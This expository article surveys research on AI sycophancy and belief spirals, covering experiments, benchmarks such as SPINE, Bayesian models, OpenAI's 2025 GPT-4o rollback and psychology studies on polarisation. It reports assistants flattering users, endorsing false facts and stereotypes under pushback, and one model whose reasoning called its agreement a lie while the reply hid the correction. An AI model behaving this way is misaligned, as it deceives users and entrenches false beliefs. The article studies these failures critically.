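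Each participant talked to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, they saw a number sequence, stated their current guess at the rule behind it and rated from 0 to 100 how likely that guess was to be right. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, and the later ones depended on the group. Every sequence in the three scripted groups below fitted the true rule, so the chatbot that confirmed people's guesses was in effect a factual sycophant.

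| Chatbot's later sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, round 1 to round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on what to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise the participant's thinking but none about which sequences to show, and 11.8% of participants found the rule.

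People became more confident when the chatbot confirmed their guesses and much less confident when it contradicted them, even if they never found the rule. The unmodified chatbot raised confidence about as much as the one instructed to confirm guesses.

The results on discovery are weaker. The researchers predicted that confirming sequences would lead to fewer discoveries than contradicting ones, but the difference (8.4% versus 14.1%) was not statistically significant (*p* = .143). The unmodified chatbot did worse than the contradicting one in a one-sided test (*p* = .043), though the two-sided 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. The largest gap, 5.9% versus 29.5%, comes from a comparison that was not among the researchers' main predictions.

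More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If the people who dropped out were the most confused, the random group's discovery rate is too high. But even if all of them were counted as failures, the rate would only fall to about 25%, so dropout cannot explain the whole gap between the groups.

The task made it easy for this effect to appear. It took a median of 5.4 minutes and paid $1.10, participants had no prior attachment to a rule about numbers, and the chatbot was their only source of examples. People with firm political opinions might be less affected. Batista and Griffiths also point out that the unmodified chatbot may have offered confirming examples because it interpreted a participant's stated guess as a request to check that guess, not because training had made it flattering. The effect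 on the participant would be the same in either case, but a developer would need a different fix.

The experiment tested the growth of certainty more directly than it tested the theorem about averages. Participants could revise their guess between rounds, so their last confidence rating might apply to a different rule from their first. Three rounds are also too few to show whether people given honest examples, whose confidence had fallen by 57 points, would eventually have become sure of the right answer.

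### Evidence from outside the conversation

In both models, the chatbot is the user's only source, but outside evidence can change the outcome. The table shows how far belief moves on average over four replies for a user who is already convinced of the false answer and voices it every time. The unit is one ordinary reply, which multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, and positive numbers mean that she becomes surer of the falsehood. An ordinary source is right three times in five, like one of the shops, and a good source is right nine times in ten, like a careful count of the takings.

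| Chatbot | Replies alone | Plus one ordinary source | Plus one good source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sycophantic, invents support | +4.00 | +3.80 | −0.34 |
| Sycophantic half the time, invents support | +1.60 | +1.40 | −2.74 |
| Always sycophantic, true facts only | +1.12 | +0.92 | −3.22 |
| Sycophantic half the time, true facts only | +0.16 | −0.04 | −4.18 |

One ordinary impartial fact for every four replies does little against a chatbot that invents its supporting evidence, and reverses the outcome only in the mildest of the four cases. One good source per four replies reverses the outcome in all four, though only narrowly in the worst. How much a spiral depends on isolation therefore varies with the quality of what the user hears elsewhere, and a friend's vague doubts may have little effect.

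The calculation gives outside evidence its full weight, as Bayes' rule requires, but it also assumes that the user keeps looking for such evidence. Someone who is 99% sure may see no reason to count the takings, and if her belief is about a friend's private motives, there may be no outside evidence to find.

Outside evidence can also arrive through the chatbot. In the models, a reply contains one fact, but a real reply often contains several, including some that the user would rather not hear. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that a standard chatbot gave people 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it, yet talking to it moved their choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The researchers think the useful information in the replies outweighed the slant. This result contradicts the idea that any measurable slant will polarise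 users, but it does not refute either model, because neither claims that all sycophantic advice is uninformative.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The naive user treats each reply as a new and independent fact, though most questions have a limited number of relevant facts. If five studies support Joan's view about trade and her assistant mentions each of them four times, she should update five times, which would take her from 50% to 88% confidence. Further repetition should not change that. If she treated all twenty mentions as new evidence, she would end up above 99.9%.

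In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace each report back to the observation it came from. They show that a report which only relays an existing observation should not change the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). A new observation should have the same effect however many relays came before it.

People often count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this as correlation neglect, in which a person treats her own information and the AI's as independent even though they overlap. It cites several earlier experiments that found this error. The mistake is easy to make in a chat. Joan mentions that the bakery was busy on a trial weekend, and the assistant replies that early signs from local shops are encouraging. If she treats the reply as new evidence, she has counted the bakery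 twice.

The assistant can also mistake repeated evidence for new evidence. Huang and colleagues gave two small language models the full history of each report, including which reports only repeated earlier ones. After ordinary training on the task, eight repetitions of old evidence still shifted the models' log-odds by about 1 on average, enough to turn a 50% belief into one of about 73%. Training the models specifically to ignore repetitions cut the shift by about 90% and largely preserved their response to new evidence. The experiment used synthetic puzzles with labelled sources. In ordinary chat, the assistant would first have to work out that Joan's encouraging news had come from its own previous reply.

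### A fixed question with two answers

The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, criticised Chandra and colleagues' model for reducing complex beliefs to a binary question and an idealised agent, and noted that it does not estimate how often real spirals occur. Because the question is binary, the model can represent Joan becoming surer that closures help trade, but not her moving to a more extreme position.

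In real conversations, the question also changes. A user might begin by asking whether a colleague has been unfriendly and end by asking whether the whole office is plotting. Evidence for the first claim does not necessarily support the second, so a rational user would approach the second with fresh doubt. A less careful user might carry over her confidence from the first. The models cannot show which response is more common.

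The model samples the view the user voices from her belief, which also affects the result. At 60%, Joan argues the side she thinks less likely in four rounds out of ten, and a sycophantic chatbot then gives her evidence against the side she favors. If she always voiced the answer she thought likelier, a fully sycophantic chatbot would take her to 99% in twelve straight replies. Deliberately arguing the other side is also a good test, since a chatbot that backs both views reveals that it is sycophantic. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, recommend a version of this test in which the user starts several separate conversations from a state of doubt, with a slight lean in each, and checks whether the evidence conflicts.

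### A belief that pulls back

Ghosh and colleagues replace the rounds of conversation with an equation for continuous change. When a user has no built-in preference for either answer, it is

d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − 2*r* sinh *H*,

where *H* is the log-odds of the delusional answer. The term *aH* is the push from the conversation, and *a* is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery. The other term pulls her back towards doubt with strength *r*, and because the function sinh grows roughly exponentially, the pull becomes very strong at high confidence.

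If *a* is less than 2*r*, the user's belief always returns to 50%. Above that threshold, a slight lean either way grows, but the belief stops short of certainty. With *r* at 0.5, it settles at about 84% when *a* is 1.5 and at about 90% when *a* is 2. A steady supply of reliable outside information can remove the delusional resting point, but its push must be nearly three times as strong when *a* is 2 as when *a* is 1.5.

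This model behaves much like the averaging rule with an anchor, in which agreement has a limited effect below a threshold and a large one above it. It also shares the weakness of the recommender models, because Ghosh and colleagues assume the pull back towards doubt rather than derive it from Bayes' rule, and they do not estimate *a* or *r* from people. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) offers some support for a two-way influence, finding that a model in which chatbots also influence users fits real chat logs better than one without that link. But a two-way influence can still be too weak to pass the threshold.

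### Effects on other people

*The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) adds a listener to Chandra and colleagues' model. The user talks to the chatbot and then to the listener, who assumes she is an ordinary honest informant. Ten rounds of conversation with a naive user who had talked to a fully sycophantic chatbot shifted the listener's belief by about 10%, compared with when the chatbot was impartial. Restricting the chatbot to true facts cut this effect by roughly 85%.

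More surprisingly, informed users affected the listener 85% to 95% as much as naive users did, even though they almost never became deluded themselves. Konigsberg explains that a moderate speaker's bias sounds reasonable and so goes unchallenged, but the listener in his simulation never judges how a speaker sounds, so this cannot account for the figure. A simpler explanation is that the measure includes missed learning. An informed user who detects a sycophant stays near 50% and has little to pass on, whereas an impartial chatbot would have taught her the truth and she would have shared it. Leaving her listener less well informed harms him, but less than a delusion would.

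*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Tianyi Alex Qiu and colleagues, extends the feedback loop to a whole population. In their model, many people try to estimate the same quantity, such as a future temperature, and each regularly makes a new, noisy measurement. A shared assistant combines everyone's stated beliefs and reports the result to them. Each person treats the report as independent information, even though it includes their own earlier belief. The assistant then learns from the revised beliefs.

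Whether the double counting dominates depends on how much the people and the assistant trust each other. Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the assistant gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the assistant's. Each pass through the loop multiplies the echo of old beliefs by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, this factor is 0.25, so the echo dies away and everyone converges on the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4, so the echo grows exponentially while each round of new measurements adds only a fixed amount of confidence. The group then becomes sure of a false value that reflects its early errors.

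The low threshold for large groups depends on the model's assumption that trust stays constant as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues accept that people may give less weight to each voice in a larger group. With a single user, the product λ₁λ₂ must exceed 1, so at least one side has to trust the other's beliefs more than its own. The result therefore applies mainly to populations. The model also doesn't strictly describe sycophancy, because the assistant gives everyone the same answer, whatever they have said. This shared answer makes people converge on one error, whereas users in Batista and Griffiths' model diverge.

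The researchers also had 100 copies of a small language model play people who repeatedly consulted an authority, played by another copy that had read all their opinions. On four topics from an online debating forum, the group's opinions ended up near one end of the scale or the other. The researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the topics, so the simulation shows that the feedback loop can occur through language, but not that people would behave the same way.

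Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that people had with OpenAI's models over a year. The diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. At each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, the trend in the study's main measure of diversity bent downwards. Among the most active users, all six measures suggested a loss of diversity after updates, though only two of the estimates were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call these results early-stage evidence and do not know what caused the drops. The results are also about narrowing rather than changes in belief, since a person may raise fewer subjects but hold the same beliefs about each of them as before.

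## How often assistants agree, and whether agreement grows with use

Chandra and colleagues vary the share of sycophantic replies in their simulations from 0 to 1. Tests of real assistants give a rough idea of the actual share, and so provide evidence on the argument's first premise, that replies lean towards the view the user has stated. There is less evidence on the third premise, that the assistant follows the user to a new position, because many tests score a single reply to a single message.

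### Approval of what users have done

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models in 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They began with 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered on Reddit or in advice columns. GPT-4o labelled each reply as explicitly approving of what the user had done or planned to do, explicitly disapproving, or neither. Among the replies that took a side, people approved 39% of the time and the models averaged 87%.

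According to the paper's abstract, the models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", and The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* repeats the wording. The figure is a gap in percentage points, which the paper gives as 48 for the advice questions and 49 in its summary. A chart caption in The Decoder uses the correct unit, with gaps of 38 to 55 percentage points for individual models. Most readers would take "49% more often" as a relative difference, which would put the models' approval rate at about 58%, but even the lowest model's rate was 77%. In relative terms, the models approved about 2.2 times as often as people did, so the usual reading understates the result.

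The comparison also leaves out replies that took no explicit side, which made up between 57% and 86% of model replies, depending on the model, and 68.5% of human replies. The counts in a preprint by Cheng and colleagues allow a comparison that includes them.

| Source of the advice | Approves, among replies that take a side | Approves, among all replies | Objects, among all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
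| People | 39% | 12% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 79% | 18% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80% | 28% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 19% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 39% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 40% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 11% | 3% |

Across all replies, GPT-4o approved only somewhat more often than people did, and Mistral-7B slightly less often. The more consistent difference is that models rarely object. People objected in 19% of their replies, and no model did so in more than about 7%. In the averaging rule, a missing objection removes a pull back towards neutral, as when Joan stops talking to her neighbours, but unlike praise, it does not push her further from neutral.

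The human replies may be blunter than a friend's would be, since most are top-voted Reddit comments.

Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum's verdict was yes, so the human approval rate was 0%. When the models had to choose one verdict or the other, they cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average. Random guessing would give 50%, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether the models favoured the poster or judged poorly. When the models answered in their own words, the rate was 56%. A clearer test would give a model both sides of the same quarrel in separate chats. If it told each person that they did nothing wrong, it would be favouring whoever was asking.

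The third set contains 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a document. It has no human baseline. The models approved of the action in 47% of the replies that took a side, from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek.

That drop from 87% to 47% matters for the third premise because, if approval becomes less likely as a user's plans get worse, the assistant follows the user only part of the way, like the replies in Joan's example that could not go past 5. This protection varies by model, with Claude's rate falling from 79% to 29% and DeepSeek's only from 94% to 71%. However, the two sets differ in more than severity, because the harmful statements are single sentences taken out of longer posts.

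### What two weeks of conversation add

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether assistants agree more when they have a record of the user. Thirty-eight students at US colleges used a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, asking whatever they would normally ask such a system, and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal quarrels adapted from the same Reddit forum and counted the replies that did not suggest the user had done anything wrong.

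Each model answered with no background, with a student's whole conversation, or with a personality profile of at most 20 sentences based on that conversation. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | No background | Whole conversation | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
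| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

In three of the five models, a short profile raised agreement much more than the full conversation it was drawn from. The profile came with an instruction to consider the user's personality when answering, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information in the profile. They could not test the memory features of commercial chatbots, which may work differently.

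Agreement also rose when the researchers gave the models machine-written conversations that matched the students' in length but had nothing to do with them. It rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. In the first two models, the students' own conversations had a similar effect, so some of what looks like an assistant adapting to its user may only be a side effect of long inputs.

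Political mirroring followed a different pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained policies the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's conversation as background. The students rated on a four-point scale how close each explanation was to their own views. Including the conversation made no significant difference on average, but it did make a difference when the model could work out the student's politics. Explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher when the student rated the model's guess about their views as very accurate than when the model declined to guess. The guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 45% of students with Claude and 71% with GPT 4.1 Mini.

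This is the closest the study comes to the third premise, because the lean depends on the user's views. But the students did not change their views during the test, so the study cannot show the assistant's lean shifting as a user's views change. Nor does it show agreement rising from day to day, since the researchers compared replies with and without two weeks of background. They expect a longer period to produce stronger mirroring but did not test this.

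### Arguing with an assistant for 25 turns

Other researchers look for change within a single conversation. Several benchmarks from 2025 use short exchanges, including SYCON-Bench, which has five-turn dialogues, and SycEval, which presents the model with increasingly forceful objections. According to Jain and colleagues, SycEval found more agreement when the user's view was in the first message than when it came later as an objection. An assistant may therefore agree at once, without repeated pressure from the user.

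Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, extended the argument to 25 turns. A language model plays a user who is sure of something false, never gives in and fits each new objection to the assistant's last reply. Half of the 200 opening questions are based on a factual error, and the other half are requests for advice based on a stereotype. A conversation counts as a collapse once the assistant asserts the user's claim as a general truth. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each commercial model had collapsed.

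| Model | False facts, by turn 5 | False facts, by turn 10 | False facts, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The figures for false facts include 2% to 8% of questions on which the model never stated the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as the judge, which might have affected its score.

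Tang and colleagues conclude that short tests underestimate sycophancy, which is right if the question is whether a model ever gives in. But each conversation ends the first time the model gives in, so the share of conversations in which it has done so can only rise with length. A better test of whether resistance weakens is how often a model gives in on the questions that remain. Claude gave in on 34% of those between turns 6 and 10, and on 7% between turns 21 and 25. For GPT-5.6 Terra the figures were 27% and 17%, and the other two models also gave in less often towards the end. The questions left by then are probably those on which the model was least likely to give in anyway, so this doesn't prove that resistance grows, but it does count against the idea that every extra turn makes an assistant more likely to give in.

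Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, so researchers can see what came before a model abandoned a correct position. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights use weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors detect metal and maintained this for several turns, but agreed with the user at turn 12. Its reasoning described the agreement as a lie and included a plan to correct it, but the correction never appeared in the reply. In the models with readable reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the reversals that the researchers analysed. Giving such a model more knowledge would probably not prevent these reversals.

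Sycophancy also varies by subject. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that accept images as well as text, reports that one model had a multi-turn sycophancy rate of 12% on visual maths problems and 58% on questions about pathology images.

SPINE's simulated user never changes position, so the benchmark tests the first premise, that an assistant will adopt the user's view, under heavy pressure. It doesn't test whether the assistant would keep shifting if the user's view shifted further. Few real users argue for as long as the simulated one does. Jain and colleagues cite an average of only 2.5 turns in WildChat, the collection of real conversations that Qiu and colleagues studied.

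An experiment by Cheng and colleagues is closer to normal use. About 800 people each had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a real quarrel, and the researchers later gave the same conversation histories to unmodified GPT-4o and GPT-5. Both approved of the user at rates close to those of a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. This suggests that the tendency to side with the user persists over several turns of ordinary conversation.

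### Agreement that is correct or merely polite

A high rate of agreement does not necessarily mean a high rate of sycophancy, because users are often right and a reply can be kind without conceding anything. Cheng and colleagues' human baseline is one answer to this objection, though they accept that approving of an advice-seeker is not always harmful.

Jain and colleagues rely on Reddit's verdict that the user was at fault, but they weakened this control by rewriting the posts as general scenarios that any student might describe. In one, a friend's long hair keeps ending up in the food she cooks, and the user asks whether it was wrong to suggest a hairnet. Many sensible people would say no, so the starting rates of 30% to 73% may include a good deal of fair agreement. The changes with context are more trustworthy, because the quarrels stayed the same and only the context differed.

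A stronger control keeps the belief the same and changes who holds it. Wang and colleagues, whose work Jain and colleagues summarise, found that models agree more with a belief when the prompt states it in the first person than in the third. The belief has the same merits either way, so the difference is a bias towards the user.

SPINE does not count sympathy or partial concessions as collapses. A human annotator agreed with its judge on 88 of 100 sampled turns. *FIGS* (2026) also aims to measure sycophancy over several turns without penalising empathy.

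### Whether replies go further than the user

In the averaging rule, Joan became more extreme only if the replies were stronger than her own statements. None of these tests measures whether an assistant's replies are stronger than the user's statements. Cheng and colleagues record whether a reply approves, but not how strongly. The students in Jain and colleagues' study rated how similar an explanation was to their views, so one that went well beyond a student's position might have scored lower than one that matched it. SPINE's lowest score means that the assistant has fully asserted the user's claim, so the scale can't record a reply that goes further.

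Individual replies do seem to overshoot users' views. One person in Cheng and colleagues' data wrote that since they didn't have to do anything, they wouldn't do anything. GPT-5 called this "a powerful realization" and offered ways to make doing nothing intentional. One example can't show how common this is. Conlon and Schwardmann's count of arguments is better evidence that replies add support. The replies gave more arguments for people's initial leanings than against them, though they included both.

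Researchers could measure the strength of replies by asking people to place themselves on a scale like Joan's, then having raters who don't know those answers place the assistant's replies on the same scale. The gap between the two placements would estimate *k*, the amount of overshoot in the averaging rule.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An assistant can also become more agreeable to everyone at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with a GPT-4o update that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. OpenAI says the new version not only flattered users but also had the effect of "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Fuelling anger sounds like overshoot, although the company gives no measurements.

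The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory of past chats made the problem worse in some cases, but the company says it has no evidence of a broad effect. This fits the mixed results of Jain and colleagues.

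OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of those required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

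The episode supports the idea that users' approval can push a developer towards a more agreeable assistant. It also shows that a developer can reverse such a change within days of noticing it. A model with a fixed rate of sycophancy leaves out this possibility. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

### Newer models

If efforts to reduce sycophancy are working, the premise that assistants often agree with users is becoming weaker. Cheng and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-4o and GPT-5. Among advice replies that took a side, GPT-4o approved of the user's actions in 91.3% and GPT-5 in 90.9%. For harmful actions, the rate fell from 67% to 57%, but GPT-5 took a side in only 8% of those replies. When Jain and colleagues presented quarrels without any background, GPT 5.1 said the user was not at fault 41% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT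 4.1 Mini is smaller as well as older, so its age may not explain the difference.

SPINE, from September 2026, tests more recent models but no earlier ones from the same four companies, so it cannot show a trend. It does show large differences between products. After 25 turns, GPT-5.6 Terra had endorsed 20% of the stereotypes and Gemini 3.1 Pro had endorsed 62%. Even the most resistant model failed on a quarter of the false facts within five turns, which makes it hard to argue that developers have solved the problem. But those rates are for a user who keeps disputing a correction. Someone like Joan, who mentions an opinion in passing and asks for help with a letter to the council, may get a very different reply.

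## What agreement from other people does to a person's view

The argument's second premise is that agreement moves people further in the direction they already lean. If it didn't change their views, even an assistant that agreed with everything would entrench nobody. Psychologists were studying the effect of agreement long before chatbots existed, mostly by having students talk to one another.

### Discussion among people who agree

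The best-known evidence is group polarisation, in which people who lean the same way on an issue hold more extreme views after discussing it. The research began in 1961, when Stoner asked groups to advise an imaginary person choosing between a safe option and a riskier, more attractive one. People favoured more risk after the discussion than before. Later researchers found that discussion strengthens whichever leaning a group starts with. French students who liked Charles de Gaulle and disliked Americans, for example, came to feel more strongly about both. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) report in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* that more than 200 studies have found this pattern in groups whose members all lean the same way at the start.

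One explanation for why agreement can make people's views more extreme is that they hear new arguments. If Joan knows four reasons to close her high street to cars and her neighbour knows another two, they both know six after talking. People who favour the closure mostly mention reasons for it, so the exchange is one-sided even if everyone is honest. In some experiments, people's views became more extreme after they received new arguments without learning anyone else's position.

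The other explanation is that people compare themselves with others. Many people like to think they hold admired views a little more strongly than average. If Joan sees herself as unusually keen on quiet streets and then finds that her neighbours are just as keen, she has to take a stronger position to stay ahead of them. Experiments support this explanation too, since people have become more extreme after only seeing others' positions, without discussing them.

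Conlon and Schwardmann found that an assistant can easily supply new arguments that favour the user's side. Social comparison seems less likely to carry over from groups of people to conversations with a chatbot, because few people want to hold a view more strongly than a chatbot does.

### Learning that someone agrees

Baron and colleagues (1996), in *Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity*, studied the effect of agreement itself in four experiments. In the first, college women's ratings of attraction became more extreme when others agreed with them and less extreme when others disagreed. Dental patients rated the comfort of the dentist's chair more extremely when fellow patients or the dentist agreed with them. In another experiment, agreement made people more confident in their opinions and led them to give more to charity.

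The first experiment is useful because extremity moved in both directions, so contradiction alone cannot account for the difference.

Baron and colleagues think agreement makes people's views more extreme by raising their confidence. Someone who is unsure gives a cautious rating, then a stronger one after another person agrees. The researchers' fourth experiment provides mixed support. A statistical analysis of the ratings fitted this explanation, but when people had only briefly seen what they were rating, agreement and contradiction affected their confidence more than usual but did not have a larger effect on the extremity of their ratings. If agreement and contradiction affected extremity only through confidence, their effect on extremity should have been larger too.

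These ratings are also closer to preferences than to beliefs, since nobody can prove a patient wrong about whether a chair is comfortable.

### Stating a view again and again

People may also become more extreme just by repeating their views. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, asked 61 students to say aloud how they felt about issues such as gun control as each appeared on a screen. The researchers recorded the answers without responding. Some issues appeared once, others three or five times. The students then marked their positions on a 29-point scale, where the most extreme answers are 14 points from neutral.

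| Times the student had spoken about the issue | Average distance from neutral |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.98 |
| 1 | 7.78 |
| 3 | 8.20 |
| 5 | 9.08 |

Speaking once made no clear difference, while speaking five times added about a point. The spoken answers tended to become simpler and more extreme with repetition, though neither trend was quite statistically significant. Downing and colleagues suggest that people drop their caveats as they repeat an answer, and then come to associate the shorter version with the issue.

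A similar effect appeared with colours. Students saw Chinese characters in shades between red and blue, described each character's colour every time it appeared, and later recalled it. They remembered purer reds and blues for the characters whose colours they had described more often. So the effect may not depend on caring about the subject or wanting to defend a position.

In another experiment by Downing and colleagues, students who repeatedly chose between two words, such as "good" and "bad", became more extreme, but students who repeatedly marked a nine-point scale did not, though the difference between the two groups fell just short of significance. The researchers think the students who used the scale remembered roughly which number they had marked. Joan, writing to an assistant in ordinary words, has no number to remember. Replies that kept mentioning that she wanted the street closed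 only at weekends might help keep her view from changing, and she might drop that detail if the replies left it out.

Repeating a view can make a person more extreme even if nobody agrees with them, so this could happen to a user talking to an impartial assistant. Sycophancy would add to the effect if it kept people talking about the subject for longer. Downing and colleagues suspect that the effect fades with time, but did not test this.

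### Hearing one's own arguments repeated

In an ordinary discussion, the people who talk most about a subject usually also hear most about it. To separate talking from hearing, Brauer and colleagues put 140 students into groups of four who broadly agreed on five political issues. The students met in pairs for a minute at a time, each speaking for 30 seconds while the other listened. The researchers planned the meetings so that how often a student spoke about an issue was almost unrelated to how often they heard about it.

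On the same 29-point scale, each extra time a student spoke about an issue made their final position 0.09 points more extreme. Each extra time they heard about it added 0.05, which could easily have been chance. Each additional person they heard from added 0.21, a result just short of statistical significance (*p* = .051). Hearing three people agree may therefore make a person's view more extreme than hearing one person agree three times, although the researchers did not test that difference directly.

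Speaking had a much larger effect in some groups than in others. Brauer and colleagues transcribed the discussions of 16 groups, taken from those with the largest and smallest effects, and found that the effect was larger where members had reused one another's arguments more often (a correlation of 0.62). The correlation remained large when they took argument quality into account.

Their follow-up experiment is the closest of these studies to a conversation with a sycophantic assistant. Groups of three students discussed six issues for 16 minutes, changing the subject when a bell rang every two minutes. Two members of each group had particular issues to raise as often as possible. In half of the groups, the researchers secretly told the third member to adopt the others' arguments and credit them by saying things like "I agree with Andy". In the other groups, they told the third member not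 to repeat anyone's arguments or even say "Good point!"

In groups with an echoing member, each extra time a student spoke about an issue made their position 0.44 points more extreme. In groups without one, the increase was 0.14 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. The difference between the two conditions was only marginally significant (*p* < .10) until the researchers excluded one group, whose members had said at least 30 times that they knew nothing about an issue. Across all the groups, the average distance from neutral rose from 8.36 to 8.85, but it did not rise reliably more in the groups with an echoing member. Echoing may have strengthened the link between how much people talked and how far they moved without making the groups more extreme overall, and the overall movement matters more for the second premise.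 However, the experiment may have understated the effect, because members found it hard not to echo one another. In a sample of ten groups, those told to avoid echoing still reused an average of six arguments, compared with eleven in the others.

Brauer and colleagues offer several reasons why echoing might matter. Hearing an argument from someone else may make it easier to remember, or the person who first made it may feel responsible for it. They favour a third explanation, that people take the repetition as a sign that their argument was good, but their experiments do not show which is right.

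None of these experiments gave people a counterargument afterwards to see whether they had become harder to persuade. Brauer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people with extreme attitudes resisted persuasion better than moderates, which is some evidence that becoming more extreme may also make people harder to persuade. However, someone who has held an extreme view for years probably has other reasons to resist that a student whose view has just moved half a point does not.

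### Being heard without being agreed with

Warm attention can make people's attitudes less extreme. In *I Am Aware of My Inconsistencies but Can Tolerate Them*, Itzchakov, Kluger and Castro (2017) predicted that people who described their attitudes to an empathetic, non-judgmental listener would feel less anxious and defensive, and would therefore notice more of the contradictions in their own views. They found consistent support for this across four laboratory experiments, including a fall in attitude extremity.

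Joan might tell such a listener that she wants the street closed, and then admit that her mother could not walk from the nearest car park. She would be less likely to mention this to an opponent who might use it against her, and an enthusiastic supporter would give her little reason to think of it.

These results point to a difference between validating a person and validating a claim. An assistant that tells Joan "I can see why the traffic bothers you" accepts her feelings without commenting on the shops. If it tells her "You're right, the closure will help the shops", it endorses her forecast. *The Listener Sets the Tone* (2018) found that good listening made people clearer about what their attitude was, but no surer that it was correct. *Unpacking attitude certainty* showed that learning that others agree does make people surer that they are correct. A sycophantic assistant often validates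 both the person and the claim in the same reply. A test that counts every warm reply as sycophantic would combine two behaviours that may have opposite effects on how extreme a person's view becomes.

Self-affirmation theory holds that people resist unwelcome evidence partly to protect their sense of being sensible and decent, so reassurance can also make them more open to it. Someone who has just written about a value they are proud of, such as loyalty to friends, should feel less need to defend themselves on another subject. Experiments on whether this makes people fairer to opposing evidence have had mixed results, and the usual exercise deliberately avoids the disputed subject. An assistant might have a similar effect by praising Joan's kindness to her neighbours, but praising her reasoning about the closure gives her something more to defend.

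*Listen for a change?*, a large field experiment, suggests that the benefits of listening have limits. Trained canvassers spoke by video for about ten minutes with 1,485 people in the United States about unauthorised immigration. The experiment randomly varied whether canvassers listened without judging and whether they told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and effects were still detectable five weeks later. Listening without judging made people think better of the canvasser, but it did not make the story more persuasive.

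That result is disappointing for canvassers, but it is also some evidence that being listened to does not entrench people's views. Many participants would have wanted to resist the story's argument, yet it worked about as well on those who had received a sympathetic hearing as on those who had not. However, the canvassers did not endorse participants' opinions, so the experiment did not test whether agreement would have made them harder to persuade.

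### Agreement that goes too far

Under the averaging rule, the more a reply exaggerates the user's position, the further it pulls the user in that direction. Research on "paradoxical thinking" suggests that exaggeration can have the opposite effect. This technique presents people with an extreme or absurd version of their own view so that they reconsider it. Some therapists do something similar. If a heavy smoker says the cancer studies prove nothing, the therapist might reply that smoking must then be perfectly safe.

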